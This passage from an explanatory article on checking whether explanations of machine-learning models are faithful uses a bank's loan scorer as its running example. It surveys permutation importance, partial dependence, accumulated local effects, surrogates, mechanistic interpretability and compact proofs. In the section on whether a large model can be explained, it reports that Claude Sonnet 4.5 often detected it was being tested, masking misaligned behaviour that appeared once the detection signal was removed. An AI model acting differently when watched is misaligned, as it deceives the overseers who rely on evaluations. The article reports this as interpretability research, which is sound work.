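A less obvious problem is that the method measures how an input affects errors, not outputs. Suppose the scorer adds 10 points at half the branches, although borrowers at all branches have similar finances and default equally often. Shuffling the branch codes moves the 10 points to different applicants but leaves the average error about the same, so the measured importance is close to zero even though the branch code changes thousands of scores. To find inputs that affect scores but should not, the bank should compare the scores after shuffling with the original scores instead of with actual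 outcomes.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence gives a curve instead of a number. To draw the curve for debt, the bank sets everyone's debt to the same value, runs the scorer on all the applicants, and averages the scores. It then repeats this for other values of debt. As a formula:

PD(x) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N cases, of the model's output with input j set to x

The curve shows the direction and shape of the average effect, but effects in opposite directions can cancel out. They cancel completely in a model that has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and outputs their product, f = x1 × x2. The true outcome is also this product, so the model makes no errors.

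| x1 | x2 | Output | Output if x1 changes sign | Squared error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |

The partial dependence at x1 = +1 is the average output when x1 is set to +1 in every case. Half of those outputs are +1 and half are −1, so the average is 0. The average at x1 = −1 is also 0. The curve is therefore flat at zero, and someone who looked only at this curve would conclude that x1 has no effect.

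When x1 is shuffled in a large dataset, about half the cases receive the value they already had, and their error stays at 0. The other half receive the opposite value, and their squared error is 4. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to about 2, so x1 matters a great deal by permutation importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, for a perfect model and squared error, the importance equals the average squared change in the output.

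Drawing a separate curve for each case before averaging avoids the cancelling. Researchers call these individual conditional expectation curves. In the example, the curve rises from −1 to +1 whenever x2 is +1 and falls from +1 to −1 whenever x2 is −1, so the effect is obvious.

The bank needs the individual curves to check most of the expectations on its list. For example, it expects that more debt never lowers anyone's score. A partial dependence curve that rises steadily does not establish this, since the score might still fall for one applicant in ten. A program can check all the individual curves and report any that fall. For the branch code, the program can try every branch for every applicant and report the largest change in score.

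### Inputs that go together

Both methods make up cases by changing one input and keeping the others fixed. When inputs are related, many of these cases could never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy values produces pregnant men. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

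The model had no such cases in its training data, so its outputs for them are largely accidental. Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and input 9 had a weight of 1.2. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time and repeated the simulation 50 times.

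When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every type of model. When inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked them above inputs 3, 4 and 5 for the forests and networks, even though all five had the same weight. It often ranked them above input 9 as well. The ranking for the linear models stayed correct, because a straight line still gives sensible predictions beyond the data.

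A smaller simulation showed the cause. It had two correlated inputs, and only the first affected the outcome. The forest had learned this fairly well where there were data. Away from the data, its output also changed with the second input, and shuffling produced many points there.

These results correctly show that the forest responds to the irrelevant input, but it does so mainly in cases that do not arise. This response matters if the model's purpose covers unusual cases, such as an applicant with a high income and many missed payments. Otherwise, the results can lead a validator to reject a model for behaviour that users will not encounter.

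One solution is to shuffle an input only among similar cases, for example exchanging incomes only between applicants with similar debts. But this makes correlated inputs look less important than they are. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that, for a weighted sum in which two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the restricted shuffle multiplies the importance of each by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9 only 19% of the importance remains, and at 0.99 only 2%, although the model's weights are unchanged.

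Researchers disagree about which error is worse. According to Zhu and Apley, Hooker and colleagues recommended the restricted shuffle in a later version of their work, perhaps because they considered made-up cases the greater danger. Zhu and Apley consider the understatement just as serious. Borgonovo and colleagues refine the restricted shuffle so that the new cases stay among the real ones if the inputs are related in a certain standard way. But their version still measures only the information an input does not share with others.

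The ordinary shuffle seems better for the bank's branch code. Most applicants could have applied at a different branch, so the made-up cases are realistic. If each branch serves a neighbourhood with its own typical income, the restricted shuffle could make the code look harmless when it has a large effect on scores.

Shapley values, a popular method from game theory, have a similar difficulty. They divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds to different combinations of the others. One version fills in the missing inputs with values typical of similar cases. Zhu and Apley show that this version can give credit to an input the model does not use. If a model uses only x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with it, then x2 receives about half as much importance as x1. A bank relying on this version could wrongly conclude that its scorer uses the branch code.

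### Accumulated local effects

To avoid impossible cases without understating correlated inputs, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects. The idea is to change an input only slightly, and only for cases that already have a value close by. The steps for debt are:

1. Divide the range of debts into intervals that contain about the same number of applicants. The prediction method *BRP-GABLE*, from September 2026, uses 20 intervals for each input.
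2. For each applicant in an interval, calculate the score with debt at the top of the interval and again with debt at the bottom, keeping everything else as it is. Take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Move the whole curve up or down so that its average over the applicants is zero.

Before the last step, the formula is:

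ALE(x) = the sum, over intervals up to x, of the average of [output at the top − output at the bottom]

Suppose the average differences in three intervals are 4, 6 and 10 points. The curve starts at 0 and reaches 4, 10 and 20 at the ends of the intervals. (Centring would then lower all these values equally.)

Apley compared the method with partial dependence on 200 simulated cases in which two inputs were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². He trained a decision tree with 100 end points, and later a neural network on each of 50 new data sets. The accumulated curves were close to the true line and parabola. Partial dependence was badly wrong for the tree and too inaccurate to be useful for many of the networks. The new method is also faster, because partial dependence runs the model 25 times as often when each curve has 50 points.

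Accumulated local effects still average over cases, so opposite effects can still cancel. In the example with +1 and −1, raising x1 from −1 to +1 changes the output by +2 when x2 is +1 and by −2 when x2 is −1. These changes average to 0, so the curve is flat again.

The curve can also mislead because each interval describes different people. Applicants at the right end of the debt curve owe more than those at the left end, and may differ in other ways too. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs with a bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of ρ. The accumulated curve for x1 is ρ(x1² − 1), which is U-shaped if the correlation is positive. But x2 is fixed for any single case, so the output changes with x1 in a straight line, and no case follows the U-shaped curve. Apley accepts that the meaning of single-input curves is unclear when the inputs interact strongly, and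 recommends looking at the effects of pairs as well.

The intervals also require values that have an order, such as debts. Branch codes have no order, so it is simpler to compare the branches directly.

### Surrogates and how well they fit

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate an opaque one. The bank would run its opaque scorer on many applications and then train an additive model or a small decision tree to predict the resulting scores. The training does not use data on whether the applicants defaulted.

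The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the opaque model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two models) / (variance of the opaque model's outputs)

A surrogate that matches every output has an R² of 1, and one that always gives the average output has an R² of 0. For the product of two inputs, the best additive surrogate is zero everywhere, so its R² is 0. Its curves are as uninformative as the partial dependence curves, but the reader can tell from the R² not to trust them. Zhu and Apley suggest a similar measure for accumulated local effects, the share of the model's variation that the curves for single inputs and pairs capture together.

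In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive surrogates to imitate neural networks with two layers of 512 units. They distinguish fidelity (how well the surrogate matches the network) from accuracy (how well it predicts the real outcome). The table gives typical errors (root mean square) on loan risk scores from an online lender, one of their five data sets. Lower numbers are better.

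| Way of summarising the network | Error against the network's scores | Error against the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate made of smooth curves | 1.71 | 2.34 |
| Additive surrogate made of small trees | 1.74 | 2.35 |
| Partial dependence | 3.85 | 4.31 |
| Shapley values, adapted to the whole model | 4.83 | 5.10 |
| Gradients, adapted to the whole model | 5.93 | 6.04 |

The additive surrogates were about twice as close to the network as partial dependence was. But on credit data from a 2018 competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company, all five summaries had almost the same error, between 0.14 and 0.16, so the advantage depends on the network and the data. These surrogates had only one curve per input, so they could capture the effects of combinations of inputs only as far as a sum of curves can approximate them.

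A good average fit can hide a serious fault. Suppose the bank's opaque scorer adds 60 points for the 2% of applicants from Hilltop, who are otherwise like everyone else. Without this rule, scores would have a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. The rule adds about 71 to the variance. A surrogate that uses only income, debt and payment history, and reproduces their effects perfectly, would miss the rule but still have an R² of 400/471, or about 0.85, which many people would accept. If only 0.2% of applicants came from Hilltop, the R² would be 0.98.

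The bank can find the missing rule by looking at the cases where the two models' outputs differ most. The surrogate would be wrong by nearly 59 points for every applicant from Hilltop and by about 1 point for everyone else. A list of the largest differences is therefore often more useful than the R².

A surrogate can also match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. If almost everyone at one branch has a low income, a surrogate might use income where the scorer uses the branch code and still fit almost as well. The bank would then wrongly conclude that its scorer rates people on their finances. Checking the fit is therefore only the first step in testing whether a summary is true of the model.

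### Combining many local explanations

The bank can also build a global account from local explanations by sorting them into groups, each representing a different way the model reaches its outputs. Averaging the explanations instead would hide exceptions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for images with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It was this method that found the blue-border shortcut in their aeroplane classifier. The steps are:

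1. Make a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a technique that links each item to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
4. Use the strength of the separation to decide how many groups there are, and have a person look at examples from each.

For the older of their two horse classifiers, the analysis produced four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. A person who looked at a few examples from each group would have seen the tag without having to suspect it in advance.

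SpRAy recovers the different strategies a classifier uses and roughly how common each is. It loses fine detail when it shrinks the heatmaps, and because it compares them by position, it may split one strategy into two, as it apparently did with the tag. A strategy the classifier uses for only a few images may not form a group. A heatmap shows where in an image the classifier found useful information, so a person still has to work out what that information was.

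In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) apply the same idea to tables of data. Their method ranks the inputs by importance for each case and groups cases with similar rankings. They tested it on a network trained on artificial data, in which only input A was informative for half the cases and only input B for the other half. The method split 2,000 cases into a group of 953, for which the network relied almost entirely on A, and a group of 1,047, for which it relied almost entirely on B. An average over all the cases would have shown A and B as equally important, which was not true of any single case.

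The method reports the size of each group and which cases belong to it, so the bank could see if one group consisted entirely of applicants from Hilltop. But it discards the direction of each effect before grouping, so it would put an applicant whose low debt improved their score together with one whose high debt made it worse. The bank could use the method to look for inputs that affect the score but should not, but not to check that more debt never lowers the score.

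When the local explanations are rules, the bank can merge them. GLocalX (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with if–then rules that each explain one output, and repeatedly combines the sets of rules that apply to the most similar cases. If two rules lead to the same outcome, it replaces them with a broader one. For example, it might combine "refuse if three missed payments and income below 20,000" with "refuse if four missed payments and income below 25,000". If two rules conflict, it narrows one of them so they no longer overlap. It accepts a merger only if the shorter list still matches the model well enough to justify the simplification.

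The result is a short list of rules that a loan officer can read and compare with the bank's lending policy, but it is less precise near the rules' cutoffs. In the example, the broader rule might be "refuse if there are at least three missed payments and income is below 25,000". This also covers people with three missed payments and an income of 22,000, whom neither original rule covered and whom the scorer might approve. If the bank shortens the list further by keeping only the rules that apply to many applicants, rules for small groups, such as the one about Hilltop, will be among the first to go.

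## Getting an account from the inside of a neural network

The methods so far use only a scorer's inputs and outputs, so they can miss a rule that affects few of the applications the bank tries. If the bank has the scorer's weights, it can also study the calculation itself. A penalty for the Hilltop branch must be somewhere in those weights, even if the bank's sample contains nobody from Hilltop. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. It takes much more work than drawing curves, and researchers have so far explained only small networks completely.

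### Features, circuits and interventions

When an application goes through the scorer, each unit in the middle layers produces a number, called its activation. Suppose one unit has a high activation for applicants with several missed payments and a low one for everyone else. The network then represents a feature (a property of the input) that a person might call "often pays late".

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one unit, or neuron, might be active for applicants from Hilltop and another for applicants with large debts. Both could feed a third unit, which becomes active if either of them is and adds 60 points to the score. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying such connections between neurons.

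A unit can be active for Hilltop applicants without affecting their scores, so researchers test a proposed circuit with interventions. The simplest is ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation, often at zero, and running the same applications again. If the account is right, ablating the Hilltop unit should lower most Hilltop applicants' scores by 60 points and not change anyone else's. Hilltop applicants with large debts would keep their scores, because the debt unit would still activate the third unit. Someone who tried the ablation only on those applicants would wrongly conclude that the Hilltop unit did nothing.

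Real units are often harder to describe. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Each feature would then be a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron would be part of many patterns.

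If that is right, single neurons are the wrong parts to study. Many researchers have therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of patterns from a long list:

activations ≈ s1 × pattern 1 + s2 × pattern 2 + …

Training keeps most of the strengths (s1, s2 and so on) at zero, so only a few patterns describe any one input. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to one understandable feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind large language models. By mid-2024, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

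The survey also reports that some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed can produce different features. The last problem matters most for the check, because if two runs on the same model give different lists of features, a validator has little reason to treat either list as the model's real components.

Two other lines of work avoid the autoencoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers between its attention steps) describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so researchers may be able to trace circuits through the original neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks trained so that each neuron has a few dozen connections instead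 of thousands. For simple behaviours, these networks contain small, understandable circuits that are enough to produce the behaviour. Training such a network is similar to the bank choosing a readable scorer instead of trying to explain an opaque one.

### A small network explained from start to finish

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four numbers. Each transformer has one layer and 8,320 parameters. The numbers are integers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of these inputs.

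Take the input (10, 50, 48, 20), for which the right answer is 50. The network processes it as follows:

1. It converts each number into a list of 32 values and adds another list that represents the number's position.
2. An attention step gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The network averages what the four numbers contribute, using these weights. The result gives points to each of the 64 possible answers.
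4. The last number, 20, also gives points to the answers directly, along a path that skips the attention step.
5. The answer with the most points is the output.

Gross and colleagues studied three parts separately: the "QK circuit", which sets the attention weights; the "OV circuit", which determines what each number contributes; and the direct path.

The QK circuit is a product of matrices, so the researchers could multiply it out into a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns and ranks them by size. The largest pattern was about 620 times the size of the next. In it, all the rows are nearly the same, and the attention scores rise steadily from left to right. The attention a number receives therefore depends on its size and hardly at all on the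 last number.

On average, a number's score rises by 1.236 when the number increases by 1. Because the weights are proportional to e raised to the score, each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.44. In the example, 50 gets about 92% of the attention, 48 gets about 8%, and 10 and 20 get practically none.

Multiplying out the OV circuit gives a second table, which shows how many points each number adds to each answer. Each number adds about 22 more points to itself than to the average other answer, so the circuit copies whichever number receives attention. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of 2,401 inputs, or 0.014% of the total.

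The rest has little effect. The direct path typically adds or subtracts only 2 or 3 points. Setting the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the order of the numbers does not matter.

The global account is that the network gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. The account also suggests which inputs are likely to cause errors, which can't be learned from an accuracy of 99.92%. If the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the 49s share 47%. With the average figures, 50 would score only about 1.5 points higher than 49, and the direct path could reverse that.

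### From an explanation to a guarantee

Someone could read these tables correctly and still overlook something. Gross and colleagues therefore turned their explanation into a mathematical proof about the network. The proof relies on a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a number:

V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

The result is a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, stress that the bound must be valid even if the explanation is false. The verifier can use the explanation to decide which calculations to skip, but it has to allow for every way the real network might differ from the explanation, so a bad explanation leads to a bound that is low but still valid.

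A verifier that always returns 0 is valid but useless. At the other extreme, a verifier can ignore the explanation and run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. This takes about 140 trillion operations for the four-number task and is impossible for a language model, which has too many possible inputs. With a good explanation, the verifier can get a useful bound with much less work. Researchers call the result a compact proof.

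Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof. The table shows three of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses about the network | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | The network consists of the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path, and position hardly matters | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
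| Sub-cubic | Also, attention rises with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The verifier in the cubic proof could not confirm the networks' answers on 4.7% of inputs, but the networks get most of those right.

The cubic proof saves work by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (10, 50, 48, 20), the verifier checks simpler inputs such as (10, 50, 10, 20) and (48, 50, 48, 20). Attention takes a weighted average, so mixing the 10 and the 48 cannot do more harm than the worse of the two does alone. Gross and colleagues proved that, for this type of network, if the model gets all the simpler versions right, it also gets the original right. The verifier has to check fewer than 90,000 combinations of the three numbers, instead of almost 17 million inputs. For each combination,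 it assumes the least favourable order.

The sub-cubic proof does not go through even these combinations. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the verifier treats them as a group and assumes the worst possible contribution from each. If the network could fail for any member of the group, the verifier counts the whole group as wrong. This is much faster, but it counts as wrong many inputs that the network handles correctly.

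The bound a verifier can prove depends heavily on how it combines worst cases. Suppose two parts of the network both depend on the largest number. The first gives 0 points when that number is 30 and 10 points when it is 40, while the second gives about 10 points at 30 and about 0 at 40, so the total is always about 10. A verifier that takes the worst case for each part separately gets a total of about 0, which would require the largest number to be 30 and 40 at once. The researchers avoided this by moving the second part's average score for each value of the largest number into the first part, leaving only small variations to treat separately. This step raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

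Across all the versions, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and the bounds they gave were lower. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a tension between an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. The bounds also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the network. Some of the proofs replace the attention table with its largest single pattern, and these gave better bounds for the networks whose tables were closest to one pattern, with no change in proof length. This is the most useful result for the check, because it means the bound measures how much of the network an explanation captures, regardless of how convincing the explanation sounds.

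### Why the errors add up

Gross and colleagues name small errors with no pattern as the main obstacle. Any simple explanation leaves something out, and the verifier must allow for the omitted pieces combining in the worst possible way. If 100 parts of a network each have an error of +1 or −1 at random, the total is usually within about 20 of zero. Without information about how the errors relate, a verifier must allow for a total as large as 100 in either direction.

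This happened even in the four-number networks. Replacing the whole attention table with its largest pattern caused only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the resulting bound worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, a good understanding of a deep network might still not yield a useful proof. They suggest that future work could aim for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

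Such a guarantee also covers only the measure and mix of inputs it was proved for. The bounds in the table are for accuracy when all inputs are equally likely, but the method can use other measures and mixes that someone can specify formally. A proof that the bank's scorer is 95% accurate would not show whether the scorer uses the branch code, but the bank could try to prove that changing only the branch code never moves a score by more than 1 point.

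### Proofs for other networks

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about how neural networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of the algorithm, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either. Wu and colleagues then found a structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked. They used it to build a verifier that ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

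Careful researchers wrote the earlier accounts and could inspect every weight in a network with a single hidden layer, yet their accounts were too incomplete to support a guarantee. A validator should therefore be wary of an internal account when the only evidence for it is that the people who wrote it find it plausible. Even the better account did not reach 95% for more than half of the networks.

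Unlike most transformers, the four-number networks have no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to MLP layers in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, as people do with hours on a clock. The neurons in these layers approximate the area under a curve, a detail that earlier explanations of these well-studied networks did not include.

All these proofs required people to work out the explanation and write the verifier by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers of a model with a single list of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, because the errors from one layer to the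 next were too large.

Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once. When only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer was kept, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while a crosscoder trained to keep features apart retained 63%. Keeping features apart makes the model's computation easier to describe, but the method is still far from providing a guarantee for even a small language model.

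In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention for one input and every input within a set distance of it, rather than for all inputs. For example, they can certify that the same few words receive the most attention across these inputs. Such a certificate strengthens a local explanation, but validating a whole model would require certificates covering all the cases the model is meant for.

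### Labelling the parts of a vision model

For larger models, researchers can at least catalogue the parts. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced, does this for image models. It relies on a second model such as CLIP, which converts both pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar vectors. The method has three steps:

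1. For each component of the model, usually a neuron, find the images that activate it most. Crop each image to the part that caused the activation.
2. Convert the crops into vectors with CLIP and average them. The average represents the component, and about 30 images are enough for it to settle.
3. For any prediction of interest, calculate how much each component contributed.

The result can be searched like an index. A validator can type "watermark", convert the word into a vector, and list the components whose vectors are most similar. The software can also label each component with the closest term from a prepared list, leaving it unlabelled if no term is close enough. To compare two models, it finds the best match in one model for each component of the other and averages the similarities.

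For an audit, experts supply two lists of concepts, one of valid grounds for a decision and one of known shortcuts. The software scores each component on each list by its highest similarity to any concept there. These scores show which components match valid concepts and which match shortcuts. Components that match neither list deserve attention if they contribute much to the predictions, because they may represent something nobody thought of.

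Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to audit a model that classifies melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The audit compares what the model's components represent with the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to judge moles by asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (whether the mole is changing). It also identifies components tied to misleading patterns and traces them to the training images containing those patterns, so developers know which data to correct. Dreyer and colleagues report that SemanticLens is effective for this kind of debugging and validation.

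The rule is close to a ready-made expectation list, but it does not exactly fit a model that works from photographs. One photograph cannot show whether a mole is changing, so no component of a model that receives a single image can represent the last criterion. Diameter is difficult too, because judging size requires a scale. A ruler in the picture would provide one, but if doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, the model could also use the ruler's presence as a shortcut. A component labelled "ruler" could therefore need a closer look before anyone decides which list it belongs on.

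The labels depend on what CLIP can distinguish, and a general model may not recognise the fine differences that matter to a dermatologist. They also describe only the images that activate a component most strongly, although weaker activations can affect predictions too. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, averaging its examples gives a vector between the two that may resemble neither. Dreyer and colleagues provide a measure of how mixed a neuron's examples are, so a validator can see which labels to doubt.

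### Whether a whole large model can be explained

Labelling the parts of an image model does not explain how the model works as a whole. Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic to aim for a complete explanation of a large model.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now picks specific safety problems and measures progress with tasks that have clear results. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how well they reproduced a model's activations. When it tried them on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering concepts that nobody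 had thought to look for.

The team's main example of what partial understanding can do came from Anthropic. In tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model often detected that it was being tested. When researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this detection and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed to understand only one thing about the model to show that the test result was misleading.

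The DeepMind team did not rule out that complete reverse engineering might work with more time. Some critics replied that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who pursue only measurable goals may miss them.

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, argued that most neurons are understandable after all and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In his view, the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a pointed V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to flames and foxes' faces, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

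Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that acquire related meanings as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay gives figures for two language models. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times reports that the new estimate is about 70%, from a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, a preliminary audit separately examined each neuron's "poles", apparently its positive and negative activations. About 90% of the poles had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

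The 1.7% and 70% figures for GPT-2 XL use different criteria, so they do not show that understanding of the model rose from one to the other. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, warns against comparing the old figure with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. In 2023, a neuron counted only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in its activations. The new counts include any neuron with one main meaning, even if it has small offshoots. A sample of 500 gives the 70% a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning.

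Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Nanda also argues that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects seems harmless, but together with one for socks it could form part of a dangerous plan. Similarly, the bank's scorer might have one unit for applicants who rent and another for applicants with a certain pattern of income. Each would look reasonable alone, but together they might pick out the customers of one branch. For the same reason, the test that Merry and colleagues proposed for readable models covers combinations of parts. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons,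 and circuits can involve many more than two neurons.

Cammarata answers that the work gets easier as it proceeds. Each neuron someone understands limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each solved clue does in a crossword, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Understanding the whole network might then be easier than understanding only the part that matters for safety. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need, but calls this highly speculative. A technical paper with details on larger models was still to come when the essay appeared.

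Nanda's objection is stronger for validation. The essay counts neurons that have been described one at a time, while a global account has to describe what they compute together. A small unexplained remainder can also matter a lot, since it ruined some of the bounds in the compact proofs even for a network with 8,320 parameters. But if the counts hold up, they would make narrower checks easier, because a validator could start from neurons that already have reliable descriptions.

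Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six directions in the field, along with studying how models learn and automating the research. They say it is unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and warn that a partial account can create false confidence. Someone who validates a large language model today can look for a particular feature or circuit and intervene on it, but finding nothing suspicious among the parts that researchers understand gives them little information about the rest. A nearly complete account is more realistic for a small network such as the loan scorer, though the bank would still have to test whether the account is true.

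## Testing whether the account is true of the model

Once the bank has an account of its scorer, it still has to check that the scorer works that way. A false account can lead the bank to pass a model it should reject, as when the scorer uses the branch code but a surrogate uses income instead. It can also lead the bank to reject a good model, as when Shapley values attribute influence to a branch code that the scorer ignores. A vendor or other interested party can also make an account look harmless, so the validator should produce the account independently or retest it.

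### Faithful, true of the world, or convincing

An account can be faithful to the model without being true of the world. Boge and Mosig's *Put it to the Test* draws a related distinction between understanding how a model works and understanding what it has learned from the data.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses suppressor variables to show how a faithful account can mislead. A suppressor variable has no statistical connection with the outcome, but it helps a model correct another input. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure and not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to adjust the reading. An account that said the model uses age would be true, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that older people are more likely to have the disease.

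The same could happen at the bank. Suppose city branches include a housing allowance of 5,000 in the incomes they record, and other branches leave it out. The allowance has no bearing on repayment, and default is equally common at all branches. A good scorer would learn to use the branch code to subtract 5,000 from the recorded income of city applicants. A validator who learned only that the scorer "uses the branch code" might reject it for treating people differently by branch, when it is correcting a difference in how branches record income.

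A test that changes only the branch code would also flag this scorer, because the change would remove the correction but leave the recorded income the same. But if the same person had applied at another branch, the recorded income would have been 5,000 lower and the score would not have changed. The bank has to know how its branches record income before it can interpret the result.

Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods, including LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence and common versions of Shapley values, assign importance to suppressors. Readable models have the same problem, since even a simple weighted sum can put a large weight on an input unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot be used reliably to diagnose models. That is right if the validator wants to know what role an input plays in the calculation, but seems too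 strong for checking only whether the input is used.

Whether an account sounds right is a poor guide to either kind of truth. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people routinely accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct, and look for coherence instead. Experts can accept a wrong explanation or, as Haufe and colleagues note, reject a correct one because the model has found a real pattern that nobody knew about. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers studying the insides of networks often check whether people understand an explanation and pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

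### Comparing outputs

The easiest test of faithfulness is to use the account to predict the model's outputs and count how often they match. This works for any account precise enough to give a prediction for each case, such as a surrogate model.

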